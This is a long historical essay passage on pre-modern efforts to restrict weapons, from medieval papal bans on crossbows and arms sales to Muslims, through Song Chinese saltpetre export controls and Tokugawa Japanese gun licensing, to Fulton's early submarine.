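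There is abundant evidence that crossbows were used after 1185. Richard died of a crossbow wound at the siege of Châlus-Chabrol in 1199, and his brother John had 84 mounted crossbowmen the next year. In 1231 the Lombard League, an alliance of northern Italian cities, undertook to raise 1,500 crossbowmen on foot, and in 1295 Philip the Fair of France ordered 2,000 crossbows for a war in Aquitaine. English kings also made archery practice compulsory. A statute of 1389 required servants and labourers to give up ball games and dice and to shoot on Sundays and feast days.

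The Church itself did not treat missile weapons as hateful to God. Gratian left canon 29 out of his *Decretum* of about 1140, which became the basic textbook of church law. The canon entered the Church's general law code only in 1234, when the Dominican lawyer Raymond of Peñafort compiled the *Decretals* for Pope Gregory IX. In 1239 the pope accepted a Provençal lord's offer of 40 knights and 10 mounted crossbowmen, which was legitimate under the just-war interpretation of the canon. Later, Flemish crossbowmen formed religious brotherhoods under the patronage of Saint George, with clergy to minister to them.

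The contemporary chronicler Orderic Vitalis doubted that the council's canons would have much effect. Canon 29 was unusually hard to put into practice because commanders had to give up weapons they already owned, while their enemies might keep shooting. The council offered no inspection and no promise that both armies would comply. According to Marek, the Church never condemned any other weapon in this way, including the far more destructive ones that came later. Governments returned to the idea of forbidding particular ways of killing in 1868.

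### The embargo on arms for Muslim powers

The Church's other weapons law, against selling arms to Muslims, aimed to weaken an enemy. Freidenreich (2011), in *Muslims in Western canon law, 1000-1500*, explains that church lawyers let Christians use crossbows against "pagans", a term they usually took to include Muslims. Selling a crossbow to a Muslim, however, was a serious offence.

Restricting materials made sense because Egypt, the strongest Muslim power in the eastern Mediterranean for most of this period, had very little timber suitable for ships and not much iron. Its rulers bought both abroad, and Italian merchants were well placed to supply them. Efforts to cut off this trade predated the papal law. In 971 the doge of Venice, under pressure from the Byzantine emperor John Tzimiskes, forbade Venetians to sell arms or ship timber to Muslims.

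The Third Lateran Council made the ban part of general church law in 1179. Its canon 24 condemned Christians who supplied Muslims with arms and, in the English translation in Documenta Catholica Omnia's *Concilium Lateranum III*, "wood for helmets". "Helmets" is probably a mistranslation of the Latin *galea*, which can also mean a galley. Timber for galleys makes far more sense, especially as the canon's next sentence condemns Christians who served as captains or pilots on Muslim galleys and pirate ships.

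The penalties were much more practical than those in canon 29:

- The Church excommunicated offenders, and churches in port cities had to announce this often and solemnly.
- Catholic princes and city magistrates were to confiscate their property.
- Anyone who captured an offender could keep him as a slave.

The last two gave other people a financial reason to enforce the law. Freidenreich notes that some lay rulers also adopted the canon, in the law codes of Castile and the crusader Kingdom of Jerusalem, and that the standard commentary on the canon called for the death penalty for selling arms. Another commentator, Vincentius Hispanus, understood that skill could be as valuable to a fleet as timber, and wanted to execute Christians who taught Muslims to build ships.

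Clement III, pope from 1188 to 1191, widened the ban to all commerce with Muslims and kept it in force during truces. Commentators defended applying it during truces by arguing that a truce only interrupted a war that could never really end. Clement allowed one exception, for money or goods that Christians exchanged for captives.

A total ban threatened the livelihood of the Italian ports, and the popes could not maintain it. In 1198 Venetian envoys told Innocent III that their city lived by shipping, not farming. He let Venice trade with Egypt in ordinary goods but still forbade iron, pitch, rope, arms, ships and timber. In 1291 the Mamluks, the soldier-rulers of Egypt, took Acre, the last important crusader city on the Syrian coast. Nicholas IV then forbade all trade with their territories.

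Licences and absolutions became a way around the new ban. A merchant could ask the pope for permission before sailing to Alexandria, or confess afterwards and buy absolution, often with part of the profit. The payments went to the papal treasury or towards a planned crusade. Excommunication thus became a business expense for merchants, and the Church had a financial interest in further offences. The ban still disrupted trade, however. Venice stopped sending its official fleets to Alexandria in the 1320s and resumed in the 1340s under licences from Clement VI. In the meantime, its merchants bought eastern goods through Cyprus and the Armenian port of Ayas.

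Genoa was equally reluctant to give up the trade. It signed a commercial treaty with the sultan of Egypt in 1290, months before he began preparing to attack Acre. Genoese ships also carried enslaved boys from the Black Sea to Egypt, where they trained as Mamluk soldiers. Popes condemned this too. The slave trade probably strengthened the sultan's army more than shipments of swords, which Egyptian and Syrian craftsmen could make themselves.

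Some evidence of smuggling comes from the buyers. About five years before the council of 1179, Saladin, the ruler of Egypt, told the caliph in Baghdad that Venetians, Pisans and Genoese were bringing him their finest weapons. He was defending his dealings with Christians and may have exaggerated, but he had little reason to invent the trade. Friars in Tunis were still troubled by the trade in the 1230s. They sent Raymond of Peñafort's office forty questions about relations with Muslims, and nearly half concerned commerce. Councils and popes repeated the ban for almost three centuries, until a synod at Cartagena in Spain in 1475, which suggests that Christians kept breaking it.

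The popes may have wanted something other than an effective blockade. Stantchev (2014) argues in *Spiritual Rationality* that the embargo mattered chiefly within Christian society, because it taught Christians to think of themselves and Muslims as separate groups and gave the clergy a means of guiding laymen. The book reports that the popes also restricted trade with pagans, heretics, individual Jews and disobedient Catholic communities. This range of targets supports his argument, since a pope who cut off a Catholic city's trade was plainly trying to discipline it.

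Stantchev's argument works better for the later embargo than for the canon of 1179. The canon banned iron and galley timber, which an Egyptian admiral would have wanted, whereas a pope who only wanted to strengthen Christian identity could have banned almost any goods. Clement's extension of the ban to all commerce separated Christians from Muslims much further but did little more to weaken Muslim fleets. The frequent public excommunications served both purposes, since they warned sailors and regularly taught the rest of the congregation about the enemy.

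Stantchev's earlier article, *The medieval origins of embargo as policy tool* (2012), connects embargoes with the great expansion of European trade in the central Middle Ages. States began to use them as instruments of foreign policy at about the same time as protectionism and trade wars. This link to trade helps explain both the appeal and the weakness of the papal embargo. Egypt depended on foreign merchants enough for the threat to be worth making, but those merchants also relied on trade with Egypt.

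The embargo failed to stop arms and timber from reaching Egypt, but it probably raised their price and made the supply less reliable. It is unknown how much this delayed any Egyptian fleet, because Egypt could also get timber from Anatolia and its rulers often preferred to spend on cavalry. The embargo lasted into the sixteenth century, when, in Stantchev's account, changes in Europe undermined it both as a policy and as a moral argument.

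### Saltpetre and sulphur in Song China

Unlike the popes, the Song emperors had their own officials on the frontier. Gunpowder, a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal, also seemed easier to control than timber. When it burns, the saltpetre releases oxygen, so the powder burns very fast without needing the surrounding air, and the sulphur helps it catch light. Anyone with wood can make charcoal, so controlling it would have been pointless, but sulphur comes from particular deposits. Saltpetre forms as a white crust on certain soils where organic matter decays, and a maker has to dissolve it, remove the other salts and crystallise it again before it works well.

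Chinese soldiers were using gunpowder long before the government tried to stop its ingredients from leaving the country. An official military handbook of 1044, the *Wujing zongyao*, gives three recipes, for an incendiary bomb, a barbed fireball and a ball of poisonous smoke. These mixtures contained much less saltpetre than later gunpowder, which is about three-quarters saltpetre, so they burned fiercely but did not explode with much force. Soldiers shot them on arrows or threw them from catapults.

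In the eleventh century the Song had two dangerous neighbours, the Khitan Liao empire to the north and the Tangut state of Western Xia to the north-west. In 1067 the government forbade people in Hebei and Hedong, the provinces facing the Liao, to sell saltpetre or sulphur to foreigners. By 1076 it had banned private dealings in both, for fear that they would leak across the border. The second ban suggests that the first had not worked very well, since the government would have had less reason to restrict trade at home if it had been satisfied with its border checks.

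The Song combined these export controls with secrecy. A description of the government workshops in the capital, Kaifeng, lists gunpowder-making among their trades. The craftsmen had to learn their instructions by heart and were not allowed to pass them on. This resembles the Byzantine arrangement for Greek fire, but the Song made gunpowder weapons in enormous quantities. In the 1080s the court sent hundreds of thousands of gunpowder arrows to garrisons on the Western Xia frontier. A weapon that so many soldiers handled could not remain mysterious for long, although shooting the arrows would not have taught them how to purify saltpetre.

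China had less sulphur than the government wanted, and in 1084 the court arranged for merchants to buy about 300 tons from Japan. The controls may therefore also have been meant to keep a scarce material available for the Song army. A ban on private dealing would have helped with that even if no foreigner had wanted gunpowder.

### How the Jin and the Mongols acquired gunpowder

The Jin dynasty finally broke the Song hold on gunpowder. The Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, founded the dynasty in 1115, after the Song controls began, and destroyed the Liao in 1125 with Song help. They then turned on the Song. When they besieged Kaifeng early in 1126, the defenders threw gunpowder bombs at them. The Jin came back that winter, and Shi Maoliang, a Song officer who lived through the second siege, described them hurling incendiary bombs into the city.

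The Jin had no known gunpowder weapons in the spring, but by winter they were using them against the Song capital. They almost certainly took the weapons from the Song rather than inventing them. They had spent the year capturing Song towns, along with their stores and workmen, and many northern Chinese soldiers had changed sides.

Kaifeng fell to the Jin in January 1127. They carried off the emperor, his father and thousands of other captives, including craftsmen from the government workshops. They also kept northern China, including Hebei and Hedong, the two provinces named in the order of 1067. These provinces produced saltpetre, so the Jin now had no need to smuggle it out.

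The Jin became capable makers of gunpowder weapons themselves. When they attacked the Song city of Qizhou in 1221, they threw bombs with thick cast-iron shells, which burst and scattered fragments. Zhao Yurong, an official who survived the siege, described them. By then the gunpowder must have contained more saltpetre, because a weak mixture would not have burst an iron case. The Song had improved their gunpowder too, and each side could learn from the other's weapons.

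The Mongols acquired gunpowder from the Jin in much the same way. They invaded in 1211 and took what is now Beijing in 1215. They routinely spared craftsmen in the cities they captured, and Chinese engineers soon worked for them. When the Mongols besieged Kaifeng in 1232, the Jin defended it with iron bombs and fire lances, which were tubes of gunpowder on spears that shot flame at attackers. According to the official *History of Jin*, these were the only two weapons the Mongols feared. This suggests that after twenty years of war in northern China, the Mongols had not yet mastered either weapon.

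Two years later the Jin dynasty fell, and the Mongols took its workshops and saltpetre. They used gunpowder in the long war that ended the Song in 1279, and they carried bombs on their invasions of Japan in 1274 and 1281. Divers have recovered some of the bombs off Takashima, where a storm wrecked the second fleet.

### How much delay the Song controls caused

The controls could have delayed the northern states by at most about sixty years, from the first ban in 1067 to the Jin attack on Kaifeng in 1126. For most of that time, the only such states were the Liao and Western Xia. Neither left much evidence of gunpowder weapons, so the policy could look like a success.

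The Liao are a poor test of the saltpetre ban because they had been at peace with the Song since 1005, under a treaty that brought them silver and silk every year. They also relied on cavalry, and early gunpowder was mainly useful for attacking and defending walls. Western Xia is a better test because it fought the Song repeatedly in the late eleventh century and besieged frontier forts. Its commanders had seen gunpowder weapons and would have had a use for them. But it was also a smaller and poorer state, with fewer workshops. If its soldiers lacked gunpowder, the main reason may have been that they didn't have the skill to refine saltpetre, rather than that they couldn't get it.

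The Jin adopted gunpowder weapons within months of breaking through the frontier, which suggests that something had been holding gunpowder back. But they captured raw materials, finished weapons and skilled men all at once, and any of these could have been what they had lacked, so the delay can't be clearly credited to the export controls. The controls probably account for some of the sixty-year delay in the case of Western Xia and perhaps very little of it in the case of the Liao. They can hardly have delayed the Jin, who had existed as a state for only eleven years in 1126.

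The Song export bans also failed for a different reason than the papal embargo. Smugglers probably took some saltpetre north, but the Song lost control of gunpowder because they lost the territory, which penalties for illegal exports could not have prevented.

### Korea and the craft of making saltpetre

Koreans under the Goryeo dynasty built ships and supplied troops for the Mongol invasions of Japan, so some of them must have seen gunpowder bombs explode. Yet a century later Korea still could not make gunpowder reliably. Japanese pirates were raiding its coasts almost every year, and in 1373 the king asked China's new Ming dynasty for gunpowder to use against their ships. The Ming court was at first unwilling to provide it.

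According to his obituary in the Korean royal annals, a minor official named Choe Museon understood that saltpetre was the main obstacle to making gunpowder and questioned merchants arriving from southern China until he met one, Li Yuan, who knew roughly how to produce it. Choe lodged Li in his own house, treated him generously and learned the method. He then spent years persuading sceptical officials, and in 1377 the government set up an office to make gunpowder and guns. In 1380 Korean ships used them to burn a large pirate fleet at Jinpo, at the mouth of the Geum River. The chronicles give the fleet's size as 500 ships, a round number that may be too high.

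The Song controls had little to do with this hundred-year gap, since the dynasty fell in 1279, only a few years into it. Mongol and then Ming reluctance to share the technique may account for part of it. But Korea had soil from which people could extract saltpetre, and Li Yuan taught Choe the method, which an inspector searching cargo for saltpetre would not have found. Choe also guarded the method. He wrote it down and left the book with his wife to give to their son when he was old enough. The son later made guns for the Joseon dynasty.

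## Mamluk Egypt and Tokugawa Japan: states that limited their own guns

Korea went to great trouble to obtain gunpowder weapons, but historians have described Mamluk Egypt and Tokugawa Japan as turning away from guns that they had or could have made. The Mamluks lost their state in 1517 to an army with more guns, while the Tokugawa shoguns ruled a mostly peaceful country for two and a half centuries. Later historians have found far more interest in guns in both states than the well-known accounts suggest, each based on a single twentieth-century book.

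### The Mamluks and the handgun

The Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250. Their best soldiers were brought to Egypt as enslaved boys and spent years below the Citadel of Cairo learning to fight on horseback with bow and lance. The Ottomans, a Turkish dynasty that ruled Anatolia and much of the Balkans, destroyed the sultanate by winning at Marj Dabiq in northern Syria in August 1516 and at Raydaniyya outside Cairo in January 1517.

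David Ayalon's *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (1979, first published in 1956) gives the classic explanation of this defeat. A horseman of the time could not reload a handgun in the saddle, so a Mamluk who used one had to fight on foot and give up the skills that set him above other soldiers. In Ayalon's view, the Mamluks despised the weapon for this reason. The sultans therefore left handguns to men of low standing, many of them enslaved black Africans, and the army met the Ottomans with too few gunners.

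An incident in Cairo in February 1498 seems to support him. The young sultan al-Nasir Muhammad had a unit of about 500 black gunmen, who had helped him defeat two rivals the year before. He allowed their commander, Faraj Allah, to wear clothes reserved for the Mamluk elite and to marry a Circassian slave woman. The Mamluks took up arms and killed Faraj Allah and 50 of his men, losing two of their own. The sultan then promised to stop arming black slaves and to sell the ones he had.

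But the attackers may have cared more about rank, race and pay than about the gun, and their victory changed little. Six months later the governor of Damascus made the townspeople supply money and slaves for a gun unit of his own. In 1503 the sultan Qansuh al-Ghawri sent 500 black gunmen to western Arabia. He later raised another gun corps to fight the Portuguese in the Red Sea, and this time he recruited Turkmens, Persians, sailors and sons of Mamluks.

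### Other reasons for the Mamluk defeat

Mamluk armies had used cannon since the mid-fourteenth century, mainly in sieges, but they were much slower to adopt handguns. The chronicler Ibn Iyas dates the Mamluks' first use of handguns to 1490, near the end of a six-year war with the Ottomans in what is now southern Turkey. The Ottomans had many gunners in that war, but the Mamluks still beat them in major battles in 1486 and 1488.

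These victories make it hard to believe that the handgun had already made Mamluk cavalry obsolete. The essay *Mounted Archery and Firearms* points out that Ayalon did not discuss the technology of either the bow or the gun, and questions whether Mamluk archery was inferior. A professional archer could shoot six arrows a minute, while a gunner could fire at most once, and less accurately. But bullets pierced metal better, and a man could learn to use a gun in about a week, while an archer needed years of training.

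The short training let the Ottomans enlarge their infantry quickly. The Janissaries, their standing infantry corps, grew from about 5,000 men in the mid-fifteenth century to 10,000 in the early sixteenth. By one estimate, the Mamluk elite had shrunk from about 12,000 horsemen in the fourteenth century to between 4,000 and 6,000 in the fifteenth, after plague and economic decline.

The Ottomans also used their guns more effectively, by fighting from wagon forts. They had copied this tactic in the 1440s from the Hungarians, who had learned it from Czech rebels. Soldiers chained wagons together, mounted cannon on them and placed handgunners behind, protected from cavalry while they reloaded. At Marj Dabiq the Ottomans reportedly had 300 such wagons, while a Venetian consul put the Mamluk artillery at 25 to 30 cannon. The governor of Aleppo, Khayr Bey, also deserted the Mamluk side during the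 battle, and the sultan died on the field.

Al-Ghawri had tried hard to get more guns before then, but Egypt still depended on imported metal and timber. In 1509 he had workmen smelt stones from Aqaba for copper, but they found almost none. In 1511 he rewarded a man who had discovered saltpetre near Karak, east of the Dead Sea. Venice promised him artillery but did not deliver it. From 1507 his main foreign supplier was the Ottoman sultan, who sent wood and copper for the war against the Portuguese. That sultan's successor invaded in 1516.

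Robert Irwin and other later historians therefore put more weight on the shortage of materials than on contempt for guns. The dispute is partly about emphasis, since Ayalon also considered shortages, in a section of his book on "other obstacles to the adoption of firearms". But a ruler who searched for copper and saltpetre and kept raising gun units can't have been trying to do without guns. Mamluk society limited who would carry a handgun, which probably slowed the army's adoption of it. This makes Egypt a weak example of relinquishment and a better example of the organisational obstacles in Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity.

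### How Japan acquired guns

According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's ministry of land, infrastructure, transport and tourism (MLIT), Portuguese traders sheltering from a storm on the island of Tanegashima in 1543 showed the local lord their matchlock muskets, guns fired by a smouldering cord. He bought two and ordered a sword-maker, Yaita Kinbei, to copy them. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), a survey of guns in Tokugawa Japan, notes that some historians doubt this story and think pirates had already brought guns made in South-East Asia. Simpler Chinese-style handguns were certainly known in Japan earlier.

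Japan was then in the middle of a century of civil war, and lords wanted the new weapon badly. Smiths in at least three places were making matchlocks by 1545. At first the guns were rare enough to be diplomatic presents, and in 1552 the shogun sent one to a powerful lord whose loyalty he wanted. A Portuguese traveller, Fernão Mendes Pinto, claimed that Japan had 300,000 guns by 1556. This is very hard to believe, because the largest known order, placed only six years earlier, had been for 500 guns.

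In 1575, the warlord Oda Nobunaga defeated the Takeda clan at Nagashino, the most famous battle of the period. Popular accounts describe 3,000 gunners firing in turn, one rank shooting while the others reloaded. Galindo García thinks Nobunaga probably had fewer guns than this and that his men lacked the training for rotating volleys, since some of their officers had taken command only days before. Nagashino may still have been one of the first battles in which Japanese armies used many matchlocks outside a fortification.

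The later growth in numbers is clearer. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, about 30 per cent of its forces were gunners. In the campaign of 1600 that brought Tokugawa Ieyasu to power, the northern Date clan fielded 1,200 gunners in a force of 2,670. Japan had therefore already gone through the expensive and disruptive part of adopting firearms when its rulers began to restrict them.

### The order of 1588

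Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had nearly finished unifying Japan, issued the first famous restriction in 1588. His "sword hunt" edict ordered villagers to give up swords, short swords, bows, spears, firearms and other weapons. Popular histories often present it as the start of a gun-free Japan.

Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, draws on Japanese historians to argue that Hideyoshi's officials never tried to disarm the villages completely. The first article of the order mentions firearms, but the second mentions only swords and short swords. Other orders from the period let villagers keep guns for hunting. In her view, Hideyoshi mainly wanted to visibly distinguish warriors from everyone else, and a pair of swords at the belt was the clearest sign of a warrior.

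The surviving lists of confiscated weapons fit this reading. Officials in Kaga province collected 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but recorded no guns. A 1590 list from Senboku includes 26 guns and nearly 3,000 long and short swords. The lists don't show whether officials overlooked guns or found few to take, but officials found many guns in villages in the following century, which suggests that they had overlooked many.

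### How the shoguns controlled gun-making

When Ieyasu became shogun in 1603, great lords who had fought against him still had their own lands and armies. In 1607 he ordered the country's gunsmiths to gather at Nagahama, an established centre of the trade. The smiths could not travel to other provinces or share their methods, and they needed approval from Edo, now Tokyo, to sell a gun. Scharre and Lamberth report that the government approved almost no orders except its own.

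This created a danger that hungry gunsmiths would sell to anyone, so from 1609 the government paid them salaries whether they made guns or not. It also bought a few guns at very high prices. A magistrate supervised the smiths, and by 1632 the shogunate had appointed similar officials for gunpowder and ammunition. Some smiths turned to making swords or tools, and others left for Sakai, a port near Osaka that also had an old gun industry.

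The size of the fall in gun production at Nagahama depends on how one reads two sets of figures. Scharre and Lamberth, who follow Perrin, give an output of a few dozen large guns in even years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd years. Galindo García gives similar numbers as period totals, with 53 large and 334 small guns for 1625–1673, and 34 large and 250 small for 1706–1714. If they are totals, output rose about fourfold, from about eight guns a year in the earlier period to more than thirty in the later one, yet Galindo García cites the figures as evidence of a decline. The alternating-year reading is therefore more likely, and it implies an average of well over a hundred guns a year.

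Sakai made many more guns. Its smiths produced about 290 a year in the 1620s, 3,883 in 1653, and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s. The order of 1607 therefore can't have suppressed Japanese gun-making by itself. Output at Sakai fell sharply only later. Galindo García gives both "about five hundred" and "less than fifty" guns for the years 1688–1704, so the extent of the collapse is uncertain. The number of gunsmiths in Sakai fell from 67 in 1695 to about twenty in 1715.

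The timing of the fall in gun production fits the restrictions on buyers better than those on makers. In 1657 the shogunate limited village guns in the Kanto, the region around Edo, to hunting and protecting crops, and in 1661 it told local officials to license hunters and confiscate other guns. The shogun Tsunayoshi extended such rules to the whole country in the 1680s. Production fell most steeply in the early 1670s and around 1700, after each round of rules had taken effect.

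Licensing reduced orders. A villager needed permission to obtain, repair or replace a gun, and officials answered slowly or refused. Families often handed down an old gun together with its licence, so they rarely bought a new one. The shogunate was also slow to pay, and many gunsmiths went into debt while they waited.

But the official workshops also lost business to other makers. Local smiths supplied villages, while the Nagahama craftsmen were not allowed to accept private orders until 1731, and those in Sakai until 1746. Some villagers bought guns illegally. The drop in output at Nagahama and Sakai therefore exaggerates the national decline.

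### Perrin's claim and the guns in the villages

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made this history famous with *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two hundred years after 1637 and returned to the sword. Kirkus Reviews that year called the episode history's one success in "turning back the clock". Enomoto suggests the story may have appealed to readers who hoped for a world without nuclear weapons. Writers on both sides of the American gun debate have since repeated the story.

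Perrin's explanation was partly cultural. The sword was central to the identity of the samurai, Japan's warrior class, and guns were foreign. The samurai were also perhaps 7 to 10 per cent of the population, while warriors in European countries were less than 1 per cent. A class this large and this attached to swordsmanship could have pushed the gun aside.

Japanese historians have rejected his account since the 1980s, largely because he did not use the archives. Their best evidence is a series of local gun counts, several of which Enomoto collects:

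| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto domain (main districts) | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Kumamoto domain (main districts) | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | More than 1,000 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 |
| Mibu domain | 1863 | 158 |

The Shiiba villages had 955 households in 1745, so there was nearly one gun for every two households. In Matsumoto the lord's warriors had 200 guns, about a fifth as many as the villagers. One estimate of the total for Japan is 150,000 to 200,000 guns, but it is based on the number of samurai and could easily be too low.

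The aftermath of the last large rebellion of the period also contradicts Perrin, who dated Japan's rejection of the gun to just that time. In 1637–1638 villagers in the Shimabara and Amakusa areas of western Japan, many of them Christians, rose against their lords. The lord of Karatsu, who ruled Amakusa, took 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. In 1639 his successor gave the guns back.

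Villagers in Tokugawa Japan needed guns because deer and wild boar ate their crops. Hunters usually owned their guns, while farmers typically borrowed one from the lord for a season or a year and received a wooden licence tag. Some licences allowed only blank shots to frighten animals. The village kept track of the guns and could refuse one to anyone it considered unsuitable. In one recorded case, a man asked to keep his gun for another year, but his neighbours thought him selfish and gave it to someone else.

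Warriors kept their guns too. The shogunate required the lord of Mibu to store 80 firearms to send in wartime. Gunners marched in lords' processions, and in 1620 the shogun Hidetada made a ritual gun salute part of the New Year ceremonies. Eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 instruction scrolls between 1608 and 1621. These practices fit poorly with Perrin's idea that samurai found guns shameful. Galindo García argues that samurai made shooting respectable by turning it into a martial art, with its own secrets and finely decorated weapons.

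The critics' figures also show that officials enforced gun control. In Matsumoto, they inspected 1,040 guns and confiscated 500. In Kishu, a large domain south of Osaka, they approved nearly 7,000 guns for hunting and scaring animals and confiscated 8,013. Enomoto is right that Japan never became gun-free, but the government seriously restricted possession, at least for a time, by removing about half the guns in some places.

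### Which uses of the gun disappeared

The most complete change was in how people used guns. From the end of the Shimabara rebellion until the nineteenth century, Japanese armies fought no major battles with guns, mainly because they fought no major battles at all. Perrin's phrase about returning to the sword is misleading because it suggests that generals chose the sword over the gun, but they had no war in which to make that choice.

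Restraint in village conflicts is better evidence that people chose not to use guns. In 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in quarrels over land and water, and threatened to kill everyone in a village that disobeyed. Historians also describe an unwritten understanding that lords and villagers, who both had guns, would not shoot at each other, and both sides generally kept to it. Protesters sometimes brought guns to demonstrations against taxes, but fired them to signal to each other. Lords avoided shooting at protesters, partly because the shogunate restricted it and partly because a lord who shot his own villagers would have lost their respect.

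Gun design also barely changed. The Japanese knew by 1643 about the flintlock, which used a spark from a flint instead of the matchlock's burning cord. A Dutch captain gave one to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities, and most Japanese guns were still matchlocks in the early nineteenth century. Smiths needed approval for each sale, so they had little reason to experiment. Farmers did not need better guns to scare boar, and lords who wanted to impress people could decorate old ones.

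Tokugawa Japan licensed gun possession, reduced official production and largely stopped improving its guns, while peace kept them off the battlefield. The shogunate kept firearms but chose not to compete in military technology, although it could have bought or copied better weapons through the Dutch.

### Why Japan could afford this

Scharre and Lamberth compare Japan with England. In 1523 Henry VIII forbade anyone with an income below £100 a year to own a gun. Twenty years later, at war with France, he opened gun ownership to all males aged sixteen or over. Japan was protected by the sea and had no neighbour like France. After its armies left Korea in 1598, it fought no foreign war until the nineteenth century, so the government could let its weapons age without losing a battle.

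The shogunate also had to stop the lords from arming against each other. Each lord had to spend regular periods in Edo and leave his wife and heir there as hostages, and the cost of travelling and keeping two households left less money for an army. Guards on the roads watched for guns entering the city and hostages leaving it. A lord could accept fewer or older guns more easily because the same system weakened his rivals. The shogun both inspected the lords and enforced the limits, which no ruler could do across the kingdoms of Europe.

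The shogunate also limited foreign contact, which made it harder for lords to get guns from European merchants. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined the Dutch to Dejima, a small island in Nagasaki harbour. National isolation worked like an arms embargo, but it also had religious and commercial purposes, so it would be wrong to treat it mainly as one.

None of this removed the risk from abroad. In 1808 a British warship, HMS Phaeton, sailed into Nagasaki and extorted supplies from officials who lacked the force to stop it. In 1825 the scholar Aizawa Seishisai urged Japan to adopt foreign weapons, and in 1842 Sakuma Shozan reported that the defences of Edo were poor. The government had enough warning to know its guns were out of date. It found them hard to modernise because the controls protected it from the lords, and an effective coastal defence would have required the lords to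 rearm.

### How the restraint ended

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy entered Edo Bay with orders to open Japan to trade. The cannon on shore were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds, while his ships carried 64-pounders. Japanese officials could not hope to drive him away, and they signed a treaty the next year.

The shogunate could not afford to rearm the country alone, so it allowed the lords to buy modern weapons. Ieyasu had set up his controls to prevent this. Satsuma and Choshu, two domains that had opposed his family in 1600, became strong enough to challenge the shogunate. Choshu's troops, many of them armed with imported rifles, defeated a shogunal invasion in 1866, and the last shogun gave up power the following year.

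Villagers had begun to treat their guns as weapons even before Perry arrived. In the late 1830s, inspectors found unlicensed guns in 498 villages in the countryside around Edo, and registered most of the guns rather than punishing the owners. Groups of outlaws and landless men were threatening the region, and from the 1840s villagers increasingly used guns to defend themselves. By the 1860s some officials were organising armed village patrols, and farmers were asking for military training.

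Japan fared much better after its long restraint than the Mamluks did with their shortage of guns, partly because it had more time. Only five months separated the two Mamluk defeats. In that time the last sultan, Tuman Bay, collected 100 wagons and cannon to copy the Ottoman formation, but he still lost. The Persians had lost to the same formation in 1514, but they could retreat to their high plateau, and by 1528 they were using their own wagon fort to beat the Uzbeks. Perry wanted a treaty and did not try to occupy Japan, so its lords had more than a decade to buy rifles and learn to use them.

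A state can therefore limit its own weapons fairly safely when an enemy is unlikely to conquer it before it can rearm. Being at peace when it decides to do so is not enough, because a neighbour may become hostile, as the Ottomans did within a few years of supplying Egypt. Skills and industry also make rearming easier. Japan had thousands of metalworkers and a tradition of gunnery, so it did not have to start from nothing. By the end of the century its armed forces were comparable to those of the European powers.

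The shoguns had limited guns mainly to protect their own rule. Rearmament helped to bring them down, but Japan remained independent. The new Meiji government kept part of the old policy. In 1872 it banned civilians from possessing military-style guns without a licence, but exempted hunting guns.

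## Early submarines and poison smoke, 1770s to 1850s: weapons withheld by inventors and navies

Like the Tokugawa shoguns, Britain around 1800 could protect its own power by holding back new weapons, in its case the submarine and the mine. It had the strongest fleet in the world, and a poorer country with either weapon might have sunk British ships it could never have fought on the surface.

Roland explains that smaller vessels posed little threat to a ship of the line, a warship big enough to fight in the main line of battle. Its oak sides could be three feet thick. HMS *Victory* cost £63,174 to build in 1765, and the navy spent about £26,000 a year to keep such a ship in service. Few states could afford many of them, which protected Britain's lead. But the hull was thinner and softer below the waterline, and a charge of gunpowder there could sink the ship. The American inventor Robert Fulton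 estimated in 1801 that a submarine to carry such charges would cost at most 80,000 livres, or roughly £3,000.

Britain could have built submarines too, but would have gained little from them because its fleet could already blockade or beat its enemies. Any successful attack would also have shown other countries that the weapon worked.

Earl St Vincent, a former head of the Admiralty, is the usual source for this argument. Fulton recalled their conversation in a footnote to *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions*, an 1810 pamphlet addressed to the American president and Congress. St Vincent, he wrote, called the prime minister, William Pitt, "the greatest fool that ever existed" for encouraging "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want", and said that its success would deprive them of that command. Only Fulton recorded the remark, and an admiral's alarm helped him sell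 the weapon to Congress. But Fulton had already made the same argument in 1803, when he told a British agent that submarines were not in Britain's interest, so he did not need to invent it for the pamphlet.

Pitt, by contrast, told Fulton over breakfast in July 1804 that the invention, as it then stood, would help whichever navy commanded the sea and do nothing for weaker ones. He was thinking of mines that small boats could release near an anchored fleet, and only a navy that controlled the water off a French port could easily get boats there. Fulton agreed that this would hold as long as nobody introduced submarines. Britain therefore had a much stronger motive to suppress the submarine than the mine.

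### Fulton's submarine for France

In 1776, during the American Revolution, David Bushnell sent a one-man submarine against a British warship in New York harbour, but the operator could not attach the explosive. Robert Fulton, a painter who had become a canal engineer, offered France a larger submarine, the *Nautilus*, in December 1797. *Robert Fulton and the Submarine* (Parsons, 1922) includes many of his letters and reports.

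The *Nautilus* was about 21 feet long and carried three men. The crew let water into a hollow iron keel to sink and pumped it out to rise. Underwater, they turned a screw propeller with a hand crank, and on the surface they raised a folding sail. To attack, they were to drive a spike into the bottom of an enemy ship and move away, pulling a mine against the hull on a line that ran through the spike.

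French ministers rejected the plan twice before they let Fulton build the boat, which he launched at Rouen in July 1800. At Le Havre he stayed under for six hours, breathing partly through a tube to the surface. Two men at the crank moved the boat at about one mile an hour. At Brest the next summer it went about twice as fast, covering 400 metres in seven minutes. Fulton spent an hour at 25 feet but went no deeper because he doubted the hull would withstand the pressure. A copper sphere of compressed air let four men stay down for more than four hours. He then tested the mine, using about 20 pounds of powder to blow a 40-foot sloop to pieces.

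Fulton had no such success against the enemy. According to Roland, he took the *Nautilus* into the English Channel to attack blockading ships, but the British knew of his plans and sailed away from the slow boat.

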